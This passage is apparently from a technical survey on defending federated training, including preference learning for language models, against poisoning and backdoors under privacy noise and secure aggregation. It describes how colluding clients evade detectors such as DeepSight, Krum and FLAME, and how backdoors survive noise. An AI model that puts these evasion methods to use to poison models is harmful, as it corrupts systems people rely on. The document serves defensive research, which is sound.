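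Counting only the closest updates stops one attacker from shifting the average so that another attacker's update is chosen. Suppose ten honest contributors each send the number 1, while two attackers send 100 and 10. The average of all twelve numbers is 10. If the server chose the number with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it would choose the attacker's 10, which scores 8,910, over the honest numbers, which each score 9,882. Krum counts only the eight nearest neighbours, so the attacker's 10 scores 648 and each honest number scores 0.

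Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 contributors, and it also requires honest updates to be very similar. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the condition as

2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)) · V < ‖g‖²,

where g is the average honest update and V is the average squared distance of honest updates from g. With 30 contributors and six attackers, the factor in front of V is 168. Honest updates may then typically differ from their average by no more than about one thirteenth of its length.

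### Why noise blurs distances and angles

Local privacy noise makes this condition very hard to meet because each contributor adds a random number to every entry of the update. If the noise has a standard deviation of s per entry and the update has d entries, the noise vector has a length of about s√d, which grows with the size of the model.

As a rough illustration, suppose each update has 10,000 entries and a length of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry. The noise then has a length of about 10. Suppose also that, before the noise, two colluders' updates have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.5.

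| Pair of contributors | Similarity before noise | Similarity received | Squared distance before noise | Squared distance received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest contributors | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1 | 201 |
| Two colluders who add the noise | 0.95 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 200.1 |
| Two colluders who skip the noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A colluder who skips it and an honest contributor | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 101 |

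When both members of a pair add the noise, chance alone changes the similarity by about 0.01 and the squared distance by about 3, so the server can't tell colluders from honest contributors by comparing one pair. Colluders who skip the noise are easy to spot because their updates are almost identical to each other and far from everyone else's.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real updates. Without noise, two attackers' updates were very similar, two honest contributors' updates were moderately similar, and an attacker's and an honest contributor's were less similar still. When everyone added noise, all the similarities fell close to zero and the distances for the three kinds of pair overlapped. When only the attackers skipped the noise, their updates remained tightly aligned with one another.

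However, an unusual update doesn't necessarily get a bad score. In the example, updates from attackers who skip the noise are closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other. With six such attackers among 30 contributors, each attacker's update would have a Krum score of about 1,700 and each honest update about 3,800, so Krum would choose an attacker's update.

### What theory says about combining noise with robust aggregation

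Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023), in *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, calculate how much noise costs when a system also has to resist attackers. In decentralised learning there is no server. Each participant sends its model, with noise added, to its neighbours and combines the models it receives with a robust rule. After many rounds, the amount by which the result falls short of the best possible model is at most of the order of

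(ρ² + χ²)(φ² + C²) + max(M − τ, 0)².

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ measures how far the robust rule's output can stray from a weighted average of the honest models. It is zero if the rule reproduces that average exactly.
- χ² measures how unevenly the honest participants influence one another.
- C is the noise level.
- M is the greatest possible length of a gradient, the direction in which one record pulls the model. Participants shorten any gradient longer than τ, and φ is the smaller of M and τ.
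- The last term is the cost of shortening gradients, which disappears if τ is at least M.

The noise level appears only multiplied by ρ² + χ². If there are no attackers and the participants mix their models perfectly, ρ and χ are both zero. The noise then does no lasting damage, because participants add less of it as training goes on. With an imperfect robust rule, part of the damage is permanent, and doubling C makes that part up to four times as large. The full theorem also multiplies C² by the number of model parameters.

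Less noise would reduce the error but weaken privacy, since the privacy loss over K rounds is on the order of φ²K/C². A better robust rule reduces the error caused by a given amount of noise. The error formula is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the damage occurs. It also assumes that the training objective has a single lowest point and no flat regions, which isn't true for large language models.

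Ye and colleagues explain why noise can help against some attackers and hurt against others. If attackers only poison a few records and then follow the training protocol, noise limits the effect of those records, which is the protection that group privacy describes. The paper's own analysis covers attackers who can send any message in every round. Noise makes these attackers' messages harder to distinguish from honest ones.

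More noise doesn't always make matters worse, even with robust aggregation. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, study the generalisation error, which is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They prove that in the worst case this gap first grows and then shrinks as contributors add more noise. While privacy is weak, it grows in proportion to

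σ · √(f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + √(d/(n − f))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, f of the n participants are malicious and d is the number of parameters. Once privacy is strong, the limit on the gap falls in proportion to 1/σ.

In the proof, attackers try to find out whether a certain record is in an honest participant's data and then act on the answer. Weak noise still lets them find out, and it also makes the honest updates vary more, so a harmful update can differ more without standing out. Strong noise defeats the attack because the attackers can't tell whether the record is there.

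Boudou and colleagues tested this with only seven participants, because their robust rule is slow to compute for larger groups. With one attacker, the gap rose and then fell on artificial data and on handwritten digits. On small photographs, where the theory doesn't apply, the pattern was similar but harder to interpret.

Under very heavy noise, a model may learn almost nothing and do equally badly on old and new data, so a small gap doesn't mean the model is good. Boudou and colleagues point out that practical privacy budgets usually lie in the weak range, where more noise widens the gap.

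### Noise as a defence against backdoors

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether noise could stop a backdoor by itself. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) tested a backdoor against training that limits the length of each contributor's update and adds noise. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round (50 of 1,000). Stricter limits and more noise stopped it but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The length limit mattered more than the noise because the attack produced unusually long updates.

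Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, which reports experiments on handwritten characters. Limiting the length of updates considerably weakened the backdoors known at the time, and adding a little noise weakened them further. This combination became known as weak differential privacy because the noise is too small to give contributors meaningful privacy. Sun and colleagues warned that better attacks might work within the length limit.

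*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared these defences with real privacy protection. On Reddit comments, the length limit reduced the success rates of three backdoors to 62%, 60% and 70%, while local differential privacy at ε = 1.7 reduced them to 45%, 43% and 55%. In another experiment, however, local differential privacy at ε = 3 left main-task accuracy at only 62%, significantly lower than with the weaker defences.

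Li and colleagues report that in 2023 Xie and colleagues proved limits on what a backdoor attack can achieve under differential privacy. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) had already described a backdoor that was much less sensitive to noise. The attack targets text models and changes only the numbers that represent rare words. Even when the researchers doubled the noise, enough to noticeably harm the main task, the backdoor worked about 75% of the time.

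These results suggest that noise often weakens a backdoor but may damage the model before it stops the attack. They don't show what happens when the server also tries to detect the attackers.

### How noise changed the results of six defences

Li and colleagues tested that combination. Their system had 120 clients. Thirty took part in each round, and six of those were malicious. Honest clients added noise that protected their individual training records. The malicious clients either did the same or added none. Half of each malicious client's data contained the backdoor.

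The table gives the results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at ε = 5. The first figure in each pair is for malicious clients that skipped the noise, and the second is for those that added it.

| Defence | What it examines | Malicious updates kept | Honest updates kept | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All | All | 100% / 97% |
| DeepSight | How each updated model behaves on separate data | 4% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 11% / 96% |
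| FLAME | Angles between updates | 2% / 37% | 70% / 59% | 11% / 69% |
| Krum | Distances between updates | 98% / 36% | 42% / 57% | 100% / 77% |
| FreqFed | Patterns in the updates' frequency components | 98% / 7% | 42% / 69% | 100% / 12% |
| MESAS | Six statistics, including distance and angle | 89% / 88% | 95% / 78% | 100% / 80% |
| FLShield | Votes by other clients, who test each model on their own data | 45% / 37% | 44% / 40% | 92% / 82% |

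The DeepSight result is the clearest evidence that privacy noise can hide an attack. DeepSight removed nearly all the malicious updates when they had no added noise, but none when they did. Without noise, the backdoor success rate was about 11%, which is probably close to what a clean model would score, since roughly one digit in ten belongs to the target class anyway. The defence was therefore almost complete until noise was added. Noise also made FLAME much less effective, though it still removed most of the noisy malicious updates.

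When the attackers added no noise, Krum and FreqFed, by contrast, kept nearly all the malicious updates and discarded more than half of the honest ones. The worked example suggests why Krum did this, and something similar may have happened with FreqFed. When the attackers added noise, FreqFed kept only 7% of their updates and the backdoor almost disappeared. In these tests, adding noise therefore made the attacks less successful against four of the six defences.

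FreqFed filtered out fewer malicious updates when attackers added more noise. It kept 6% of them at ε = 10 (a lower ε means more noise and stronger privacy), 7% at ε = 5 and 42% at ε = 1. Backdoor success rose from 11% to 12% and then to 61%. Without any defence, lowering ε from 10 to 1 reduced backdoor success from 97% to 77%. Stronger privacy therefore weakened the backdoor but also made FreqFed worse at filtering it out, and the second effect was larger.

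With only two malicious clients per round, however, the noise hurt the attack more by weakening it than it helped by hiding it. DeepSight still kept all of the attackers' noisy updates, but the backdoor succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 68% when the attackers skipped the noise.

Differences between honest clients also made malicious updates harder to detect. In the tests above, each client had more of one digit than of the others. When all clients had a similar mix of digits, FLAME kept only 2% of the noisy malicious updates instead of 37%, and backdoor success fell from 69% to 11%. Such differences are a concern for preference data because honest people's preferences can vary widely.

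Li and colleagues also tested a text task, classifying tweets as positive or negative. DeepSight kept every malicious update, with or without noise, and FLAME removed 99% of them in both cases. Most backdoors succeeded almost every time. But the models classified only about 55–67% of ordinary tweets correctly, and guessing would get about 50%, so the results are weak evidence about language models that work well.

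### The accuracy cost of stopping a coordinated attack

Li and colleagues designed a coordinated attack for private federated learning that succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across their datasets and defences. Attackers who added ordinary noise succeeded 57.5% of the time, and those who added none succeeded 51.9% of the time.

One countermeasure, adding noise at the server as well, reduced the attack's success on MNIST from 99.91% to 42.45%, but accuracy fell from 88.24% to 11.18%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Another, discarding some updates at random, reduced the attack's success only slightly, while accuracy fell more noticeably.

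A strict deadline might exclude attackers who need extra time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that, in their example, an honest client would take about 5.9 seconds per round and a malicious one about 6.7. A deadline can separate the two only if all clients have similar devices and connections. On a real network, a tight deadline would also exclude honest people with slow phones, and the model would learn mostly from those with better equipment.

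Some defences worked better when privacy was weaker. At ε = 10, Krum, FLAME and FreqFed reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST to between 11% and 14%. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time against the other three defences.

Robust aggregation can also reduce accuracy when privacy is strong. At ε = 1, with attackers who added ordinary noise, the model reached 79% accuracy without a defence, but only 65% with Krum, 55% with FLAME and 11% with FLShield. This is probably because these defences discard many honest updates, which leaves fewer to average out the noise. DeepSight barely reduced accuracy, but it kept every malicious update.

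### Attacks that stop a model from learning

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, studied attackers who try to ruin the whole model, unlike a backdoor, which leaves its ordinary behaviour intact. They simulated 20 clients training image classifiers under three local privacy systems. With ordinary averaging, two malicious clients were enough to ruin the model. In one system, those two clients raised the error rate on MNIST from about 5% to at least 85%, even when they applied the privacy noise as instructed.

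The researchers then added Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. They assumed that attackers could intercept the honest clients' noisy reports and adapt to the defence. In two of the systems, the error rate under Multi-Krum rose noticeably when 10% of clients were malicious and exceeded 60% at 15%. Under trimmed mean, error rates on MNIST were as high as 90% when 15% of clients were malicious.

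Stronger privacy made these attacks easier. At ε = 0.75, attacks that compromised 5–10% of clients were highly effective against the same two systems, despite robust aggregation. The default settings were ε = 13 on MNIST and ε = 85 on a harder set of photographs, and the latter offers very little formal privacy. The simulations were also small, so 5% of clients was a single client.

The third system, LDP-FL, is the closest to randomised response on preference labels. For each parameter, a client sends one of just two possible values. If the allowed range is centred on m and extends r in each direction, the two values are

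m + r · c(ε) and m − r · c(ε),

where c(ε) is the same correction factor as for noisy labels. At ε = 0.75, both values are about 2.8 times as far from the centre as any true parameter can be. The client chooses between them at random so that the average is correct. An attacker can skip this random choice and always send the more damaging value, and the server can't reject that value because honest clients send it too.

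Trimmed mean is unsuitable for this system because each parameter has only two possible values. Multi-Krum still worked fairly well on simple images, where attackers needed 20–25% of the clients to do serious damage. On harder images, they needed only 5–10%. Larger privacy budgets, which mean less noise, made the system more accurate and more resistant to poisoning. Even without an attacker, the noise could prevent learning. In one test, training worked at ε = 0.674 and failed at ε = 0.673.

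These findings are consistent with the ones on backdoors. An attacker who wants a specific hidden behaviour must change the model precisely, and noise can disrupt that change. An attacker who only wants the model to fail doesn't need that precision, and the noise has already brought the model closer to failure.

### How the defences perform on language models without noise

Detection can also fail without privacy noise, so not every failure in a private system is due to privacy. For comparison, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on example conversations held by ten clients, three of which had harmful examples. Clients sent LoRA updates, which change a small set of added parameters and leave the original model unchanged. The training used example answers, not preference comparisons.

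The researchers gave the trained model harmful requests and scored its answers by searching for phrases that indicate unsafe content, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, and LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of ordinary conversations.

| How the server combined updates | BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails and WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no malicious clients | 90.8 | 84.8 |
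| Average | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| FLAME | 52.5 | 43.5 |
| Trained probe, three versions | 84.4–91.9 | 79.4–82.1 |

Multi-Krum helped a little with one set of conversations and did worse than plain averaging with the other. However, only three clients took part in each round, and Krum's guarantee requires at least five to handle one attacker. With three of the ten clients malicious, attackers would also outnumber honest clients in about 18% of rounds. The small rounds may therefore explain the poor results as much as the language model does.

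The probe, a simple classifier, did much better. Tao and colleagues trained it beforehand on updates they had labelled as harmless or malicious. It uses the direction of an update's changes to the model's first layer to estimate how likely the update is to be malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight. One version kept the safety score at 94 even when half of the clients were malicious.

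Training the probe requires examples of the attack in advance, so the probe might not detect an attacker with a new aim. The researchers trained it on harmful examples from the same collections that the attackers used, although they excluded the specific examples used in the attack. They also had to train a separate probe for each language model, and all clients had to start from the same random values.

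A trained probe might still cope with privacy noise better than Krum does. Krum compares whole updates, so the noise in every entry affects it, while a probe that measures a single direction is affected only by the noise along that direction. In the earlier example with 10,000 entries, the noise had a total length of 10 but a standard deviation of only 0.1 in any one direction. A malicious update with a length of 1 in the probe's direction would still be easy to detect. Tao and colleagues didn't add privacy noise, so this remains to be tested.

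### From model updates to preference labels

None of these experiments used preference data, and how well their results apply to it depends on what contributors send. If a phone computes a model update from its owner's ratings and adds noise, the server receives a long vector much like those in the experiments. The results apply fairly directly in that case, although the models and attacks would differ. If contributors instead send noisy labels, the server receives only one bit per comparison.

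A preference label is a single bit, so it has no length or direction that could look unusual. If several people judged the same two answers, Krum would return the majority choice. Skipping the noise is also much harder to notice in a label, which is still A or B without it, than in a model update, where the missing noise affects thousands of entries at once. However, nobody can send an enormous label, so attacks that rely on very long updates have no equivalent.

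Distances and angles become useful again when a server can link labels from the same contributor. If the server records a preference for A as +1 and for B as −1, the cosine similarity between two people's labels on the same comparisons depends only on how often they agree. Comparing angles is therefore subject to the losses from randomised response described earlier for measuring agreement.

Those losses are much smaller than in the example with 10,000 entries, but people rarely share that many comparisons. A group of colluders large enough to reveal a pattern across many pairs would be easier to find.

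The problem is much smaller if a trusted trainer adds the noise, because the trainer can remove suspicious labels or updates before adding it. Li and colleagues point out that their coordinated attack would then have no client noise to conceal it. The privacy guarantee would have to cover the filtering too, because one person's data can affect whether the trainer removes someone else's.

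## Secure aggregation and the checks that can be restored under encryption

Because secure aggregation lets a server see only totals, defences that compare individual contributions stop working. Researchers have restored some checks by letting the server compare small groups, learn how far apart contributions are, or require proof that each hidden value stays within a limit. Such proofs stop a contributor from voting twice or outweighing everyone else, but not from casting a valid vote for the answer they think is worse.

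### How random masks cancel

Suppose three contributors judge the same two answers, and each enters 1 for answer A or 0 for answer B. Each pair agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99: 37 for contributors 1 and 2, 81 for contributors 1 and 3, and 54 for contributors 2 and 3. The lower-numbered contributor in each pair adds the secret to their vote, and the other subtracts it from theirs. All results wrap around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

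| Contributor | Vote | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +37 + 81 | 19 |
| 2 | 0 | −37 + 54 | 17 |
| 3 | 1 | −81 − 54 | 66 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The server receives 19, 17 and 66, which add up to 102, or 2 after wrapping around. It learns that A won by two votes to one. Each number it received was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whichever way the person voted. However, a total of 0 or 3 would reveal every vote.

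Real systems mask long lists of numbers in the same way, and they must also cope with people who disconnect. If contributor 3 disappears, the other two numbers add up to 36, and the server has to remove 81 and 54 to get the correct total of 1. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes the usual solution, in which contributors split their secrets into shares beforehand and give them to one another. The remaining contributors can then help the server rebuild a missing person's masks.

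But if contributor 3's message was only late, the server could now unmask it. To prevent this, each contributor also adds a private mask. The server may collect the shares of a contributor's pairwise secrets or private mask, but never both.

### What the server can no longer check

Masking makes identical updates from two colluders look unrelated. Krum therefore can't measure the distances between the original updates, and a clustering defence can't group similar ones. The server also can't calculate the agreement rates that help to expose colluders.

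Masking also prevents the server from checking that each vote is valid, which is a basic check in ordinary voting systems. If contributor 2 enters −1 instead of 0, the total falls to 1 and A appears to lose by two votes to one, so contributor 2 has in effect voted twice. The server would reject the −1 if it could see it, but it sees only the total, and 1 is a valid total.

### Federated preference learning has yet to face attackers

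Secure aggregation would suit federated learning on preference data. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes a recent form of this learning, in which each client represents a whole group, such as the survey respondents of one country. The groups first train a preference predictor together by sending model updates to the server, which averages them. The server's language model then answers survey questions, and the server sends the answers to every group. Each group scores them from 0 to 1 with the predictor, and the server combines the scores into a reward for PPO.

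APPA keeps the raw preference data local, but it doesn't use secure aggregation, so the server sees each group's scores. Srewa and colleagues tested it on three models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured how evenly the trained model served the groups, but they didn't test what a malicious group could do.

Such a group may be able to exploit the way APPA promotes fairness. APPA weights each group in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where h is a running average of the group's past scores, so groups that the model has served badly count for more. A malicious group could report low scores for most answers and high scores for the ones it wanted to promote. In a rough calculation with eight groups, if seven average 0.8 and the malicious one averages 0.5, the malicious group has about 80% of the influence on the combined reward, compared with 12.5% under a simple average.

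A server with access to the scores might detect this, although an honest group with neglected views would look much the same. Secure aggregation could in principle hide the scores, because APPA's formulas need only sums over the groups. The server could then no longer identify which group had gained so much influence.

### Adding up small groups

One remedy is to hide contributions within small groups and compare the groups. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the server divides the clients at random into buckets of equal size, averages the updates in each bucket and combines the averages with a robust rule. The buckets are mainly meant to improve the method's accuracy in theory, but Zhu and colleagues say the design combines naturally with secure aggregation. They assume that the server follows the protocol and doesn't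 collude with any client.

Bucket size determines how much privacy people get and how well the defence works. The table assumes that 5% of contributors are malicious and that everyone in a bucket votes on the same comparison. It also assumes that each person picks the more popular answer 84% of the time, which matches the agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors.

| People per bucket | Buckets without a malicious member | Buckets in which everyone picks the popular answer |
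|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 42% |
| 10 | 60% | 17% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |

If everyone in a bucket votes the same way, the bucket's aggregate reveals every member's vote, so buckets of five offer little privacy for single labels. With 14 or more people per bucket, most buckets contain an attacker, and a robust rule can no longer rely on a majority of buckets being free of attackers. Larger buckets also make attackers harder to spot, because averaging over 20 people divides one attacker's deviation by 20 but honest variation by only about 4.5.

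### Revealing only the distances

BREA, a system by So and colleagues, shows the server how far apart the users' updates are but not the updates themselves. Each user splits their update into shares, and a few shares reveal nothing about it. The users calculate distances on the shares, and the server combines the results into the true distance between each pair of updates. The server then chooses updates that lie close together, much as Krum does, and the users help it add up only those.

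With N users, BREA can withstand A malicious ones if

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T),

where m is the number of updates the server selects, D is the number of users who may drop out and T is the number who may pool their shares to spy on others. The researchers tested it with 40 users, up to 12 of them malicious, and its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary federated averaging. By the formula, a system of that size could also cope with five dropouts and five spies. The work grows with the square of the number of users, however, and the convergence proof assumes that all users have similar data. So and colleagues acknowledge that a large distance may come from unusual data rather than an attack.

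For single preference labels, the distances would reveal almost everything. Two people who chose the same answer are at distance 0, and two who disagreed are at distance 1, so the server could sort everyone into two groups. The total would usually show which group had chosen A.

Distances are more useful when the lists of labels are long. If two people judge the same 300 comparisons and record each choice as 0 or 1, the squared distance between their lists is the number of comparisons on which they disagree. Traganitis and Giannakis's method for finding colluders starts from this kind of information, so a developer could use BREA's distances to look for colluders without seeing anyone's labels.

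A server that secretly controlled two accounts could abuse such a system by giving both the same labels except on one comparison. Each person's distances to the two accounts would then reveal how that person had voted on that comparison.

### Comparing each contribution with a trusted example

A server with a small dataset that it trusts can calculate its own update and favour contributors whose updates point the same way. ByITFL, the system in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2024), does this on hidden updates. It gives each contributor the trust score

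max(0, cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the contributor's update and the server's. It first scales all updates to the same length, so nobody gains influence by sending a large one. The server learns the weighted average but neither the individual scores nor the distances. Xia and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol.

The contributors calculate the scores on shares, which allow only addition and multiplication. ByITFL therefore replaces the max function with a polynomial of degree k that approximates it. In the simplest version, the number of participants n must satisfy

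n ≥ 2b + (k + 2)t + p + 1

to withstand b malicious users, t users who spy together and p dropouts. With k = 4 and ten of each, that means at least 91 participants. The data each participant sends grows at least with the cube of n, so doubling the number of participants makes everyone send at least eight times as much.

For preference data, the trusted examples might be comparisons labelled by the developer's staff. Contributors whose judgements disagreed overall with the staff's would then get a weight near zero, whether they were malicious or held different values. An attacker who labelled most comparisons honestly would still get a high weight.

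### Learning about contributors from successive totals

A server can learn about individuals by comparing totals from different rounds. Suppose a vote for A counts as 1. If three people's votes total 2, and the same votes without contributor 3's total 1, then contributor 3 chose A. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes 2023 work by So, Ali and colleagues showing that a server can infer clients' data this way over many rounds of training unless it chooses the participants carefully.

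A defender could use the same leak to judge the quality of contributors. After each round, the server would test the model on trusted comparisons and record who had taken part. Contributors whose rounds regularly led to poor test results would become suspects.

The signal would be weak. Suppose a poisoner takes part in a quarter of the rounds and lowers the test score by one point each time, while other causes make the score vary by about five points. The server would need roughly 530 rounds before the poisoner's effect reached twice the sampling error. A backdoor with a secret trigger might not lower the score at all. Any method of choosing participants that stopped the leak would also deprive the defender of this evidence.

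### Proving that a hidden vote is valid

Validity proofs don't compare contributors with one another. Each contributor proves that their own hidden contribution obeys a public rule. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, set out the general approach and its building blocks. For a single vote x, a proof could work as follows:

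1. The contributor chooses a random number r and sends the commitment C = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. The random number hides the vote, and the contributor can't later find a different vote that fits the same C.
2. The contributor proves that x is at least 0 and less than 2ᵇ. With b = 1, only 0 and 1 pass.
3. The contributor sends the masked vote and proves that it contains the same x as the commitment.
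4. The server checks the proofs, rejects contributors whose proofs fail and obtains the total of the remaining votes.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their votes, so the server can work with totals without opening any single commitment.

Proving a limit on a number without showing the number may sound impossible, but Armadillo, the system of Ma and colleagues, does it with an old piece of number theory. Every whole number from 0 upwards is the sum of four squares. To prove that x lies between −B and B, a contributor finds whole numbers a₁ to a₄ such that

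B² = x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²,

then proves that the equation holds without revealing x or the other four numbers. If B is 5 and x is 3, the squares must add up to 16, and 4² + 0² + 0² + 0² works. If x is 6, they would have to add up to −11, which is impossible. A further proof keeps the hidden numbers small enough that they can't satisfy the equation by wrapping around.

Most of these systems limit either the size of each entry in a list or the list's Euclidean length. Both limits make sense for votes. Suppose a contributor records +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for each skipped comparison. Limiting each entry to 1 allows one vote per comparison, and limiting the length to 10 allows at most 100 votes in total, because the squared length equals the number of votes.

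### What the proofs cost

Costs and guarantees vary between systems. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds proofs of size limits to masked updates like those in the example above. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), contributors check shares of one another's proofs, so the server can enforce any public rule that can be written as additions and multiplications. *ACORN* (Bell and colleagues, 2023) has much smaller proofs than RoFL. One version detects cheating, and a more robust version also removes the cheaters.

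Armadillo aims to do the same as the robust version of ACORN in fewer rounds of communication. Contributors encrypt their updates under their own short keys, and the server adds up the encrypted updates. A committee of contributors then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the total.

| System | Server it protects contributors from | What contributors can prove | Data each contributor sends | Reported time | After a failed proof |
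|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | One that may break the rules | Any suitable public rule | Grows with model size and the square of the number of contributors | 2.4 s per round with 100 contributors | Removes the contributor and continues |
| RoFL | One that may break the rules, but without a full security proof | Size limits | Grows roughly with model size | Up to 53 times RiseFL's computation | Stops the round |
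| ACORN, robust version | One that is curious but follows the rules | Size limits | Grows roughly with model size | At least 203–341 s with 1,000 contributors | Removes the contributor and continues |
| Armadillo | One that is curious but follows the rules | Size limits | 166–660 KB | 37–55 s with 1,000 contributors | Removes the contributor and continues |

The last column matters in practice because, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out, if a system has to stop whenever it finds a bad contribution, a single attacker can block training by sending one every round.

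Only the times for ACORN and Armadillo come from the same test, a simulation. Bell and colleagues hadn't implemented the robust version of ACORN, so Ma and colleagues estimated its performance. Most of the difference between the two systems' times comes from waiting for slow devices. A system that can tolerate losing 10% of contributors overall can lose about 3.3% in each round if it has three rounds, but only 1.1% if it has nine, so a system with more rounds must wait longer in each one. Armadillo waited 12 seconds in each of its three rounds, and ACORN waited 22.5 to 25.5 seconds in each of its 9 to 13 rounds.

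EIFFeL's running time depends heavily on model size. With 10,000 parameters, Zhu and colleagues found that its proofs took 161 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds for training. Their own system, RiseFL, checks only how strongly an update points in several random directions, which shows with high probability whether the update is far too long. Contributors needed up to 28 times less computation than with ACORN, 53 times less than with RoFL and 164 times less than with EIFFeL. However, an update slightly over the length limit may pass.

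None of this is close to practical for large language model updates, and Ma and colleagues say such models are outside Armadillo's scope. A contributor needed about 1.1 seconds of computation for a list of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for 16,000. If time and data kept growing in proportion to the length of the list, a LoRA update with 10 million numbers would take about two and a half hours and 320 MB per round.

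Votes require much less time and data. A list of about 1,000 votes would fit into Armadillo's smallest test, which took 1.1 seconds and 166 KB. But contributors would have to vote on the same list of comparisons, which rules out ratings of private conversations.

Some proofs check more than size limits. In *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each contributor calculates their own trust score by comparing their update with the server's reference update, then proves the calculation is correct. Fan and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than existing methods. But their design uses two servers, and Ma and colleagues note that critics of such designs doubt whether servers owned by one organisation can be trusted not to collude.

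### Auditing inside trusted hardware

Special hardware can make most of this cryptography unnecessary. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. Contributors could send their encrypted labels to the enclave, where a program could compare them, look for colluders with any of the usual methods and release only the total.

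Remote attestation lets contributors check which program the enclave is running. The enclave produces a signed report containing a fingerprint of the program's code, and the processor's manufacturer vouches for the signing key. The report shows that the program is the expected one, but somebody still has to inspect the code and judge whether it protects contributors.

A dishonest server could also restart the enclave from an old saved state, repeat a round with different contributors and compare the results to work out what someone had sent. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) prevent this by having randomly chosen clients audit the enclave's state in each round. For illustration, if 10% of clients colluded with the server and a forged state needed the approval of eight random auditors, the forgery would succeed about once in 100 million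 attempts.

Takagi and Hasegawa designed the audit to protect clients from the server, and it doesn't check clients for poisoning. An enclave that checked for poisoning would need access to every label, and contributors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody found a flaw in the hardware. The list of contributors it removed could also reveal something about how they had voted.

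### Why a valid vote need not be sincere

In the three-person example, a validity proof would stop contributor 2 from entering −1. But suppose contributor 1, who really prefers A, decides to help B:

1. Contributor 1 enters 0 instead of 1 and commits to it.
2. The proof that 0 is either 0 or 1 is correct, so the server accepts it.
3. The total is 1, and A appears to lose by two votes to one.

The outcome is the same as when contributor 2 entered −1, but now every proof is genuine. Someone who sincerely preferred B would have sent the same kind of commitment and proof, so neither reveals whether the preference is sincere. Ma and colleagues state this limit in their definition of security, under which malicious clients can affect the result "only by misreporting their private inputs". The proofs discussed earlier, which showed that contributors had added privacy noise, had the same limit.

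Checking that each vote is valid limits how much damage one account can do. In the earlier group of 10,000 contributors, 200 colluders raised A's share from 50% to 51%, and all 200 would pass the check. Without it, a single account could have had the same effect by entering 100 extra votes.

A more elaborate rule wouldn't solve the problem. The rule has to be public so that honest contributors can follow it, so an attacker can also test a contribution against it before sending it. Hardware that certified that a real person clicked wouldn't show what that person believed either.

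A size limit on model updates doesn't separate honest labels from false ones, even though a false label can produce an update about seven times as large, as in the earlier example. A limit set between the two sizes would reject the false label, but it would also reject labels from people who sincerely preferred the other answer, and the model can learn the most from those people. Early in training, when the model scores both answers about equally, every label's update has a weight of about 0.5, so a strict limit would reject nearly everyone.

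### Which attacks size limits stop

Size limits work well against attackers who send enormous updates. Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs. Without a limit, a client that took part in only one round could plant a backdoor by making its update 30 times larger for digits and 100 times larger for photographs. A size limit stopped this attack, even when the attacker knew the limit and adapted to it.

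In the next test, one malicious client took part in every round, among 30 clients for digits and 40 for photographs. Without a limit, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time on digits and more than 80% on photographs. A suitable limit prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images. These backdoors targeted common inputs, such as the digit 7, so honest clients kept sending updates that corrected the error.

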